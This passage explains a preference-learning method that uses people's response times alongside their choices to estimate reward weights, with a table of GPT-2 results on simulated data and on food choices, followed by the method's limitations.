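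One remedy is to record response times, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Under a standard model of decision-making, the average choice divided by the average response time equals 2φ·θ, which is linear in the reward weights θ. The method therefore estimates both averages for each question from several people who share a reward. This reintroduces groups of like-minded people, although it does not require a fixed list of groups.

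They tested the idea with GPT-2, a small language model, on simulated choices and on 42 people's choices between risky food options. "Unseen" people came from a different distribution in the simulation, and from a group of participants left out of training in the food data. The table gives the share of choices predicted correctly:

| Test | Familiar people, choices only | Familiar people, with response times | Unseen people, choices only | Unseen people, with response times |
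|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 92.5% | 90.5% | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food, 4 earlier choices | 60.6% | 63.3% | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| Food, 8 earlier choices | 67.9% | 68.1% | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Food, 16 earlier choices | 67.5% | 71.0% | 63.1% | 70.5% |

In the simulation, response times helped most with unseen people. The gains on real choices were smaller, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reliable response times may be hard to collect.

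This approach can predict the choices of a newcomer who falls between two types without treating them as a special case. It does not estimate how many types exist or how likely the newcomer is to belong to a new one, so it gives no warning when a person is unlike anyone in the training data. It also handles only single comparisons, not long sequences of actions. No published study seems to have compared it with a Dirichlet process mixture on the same newcomers.
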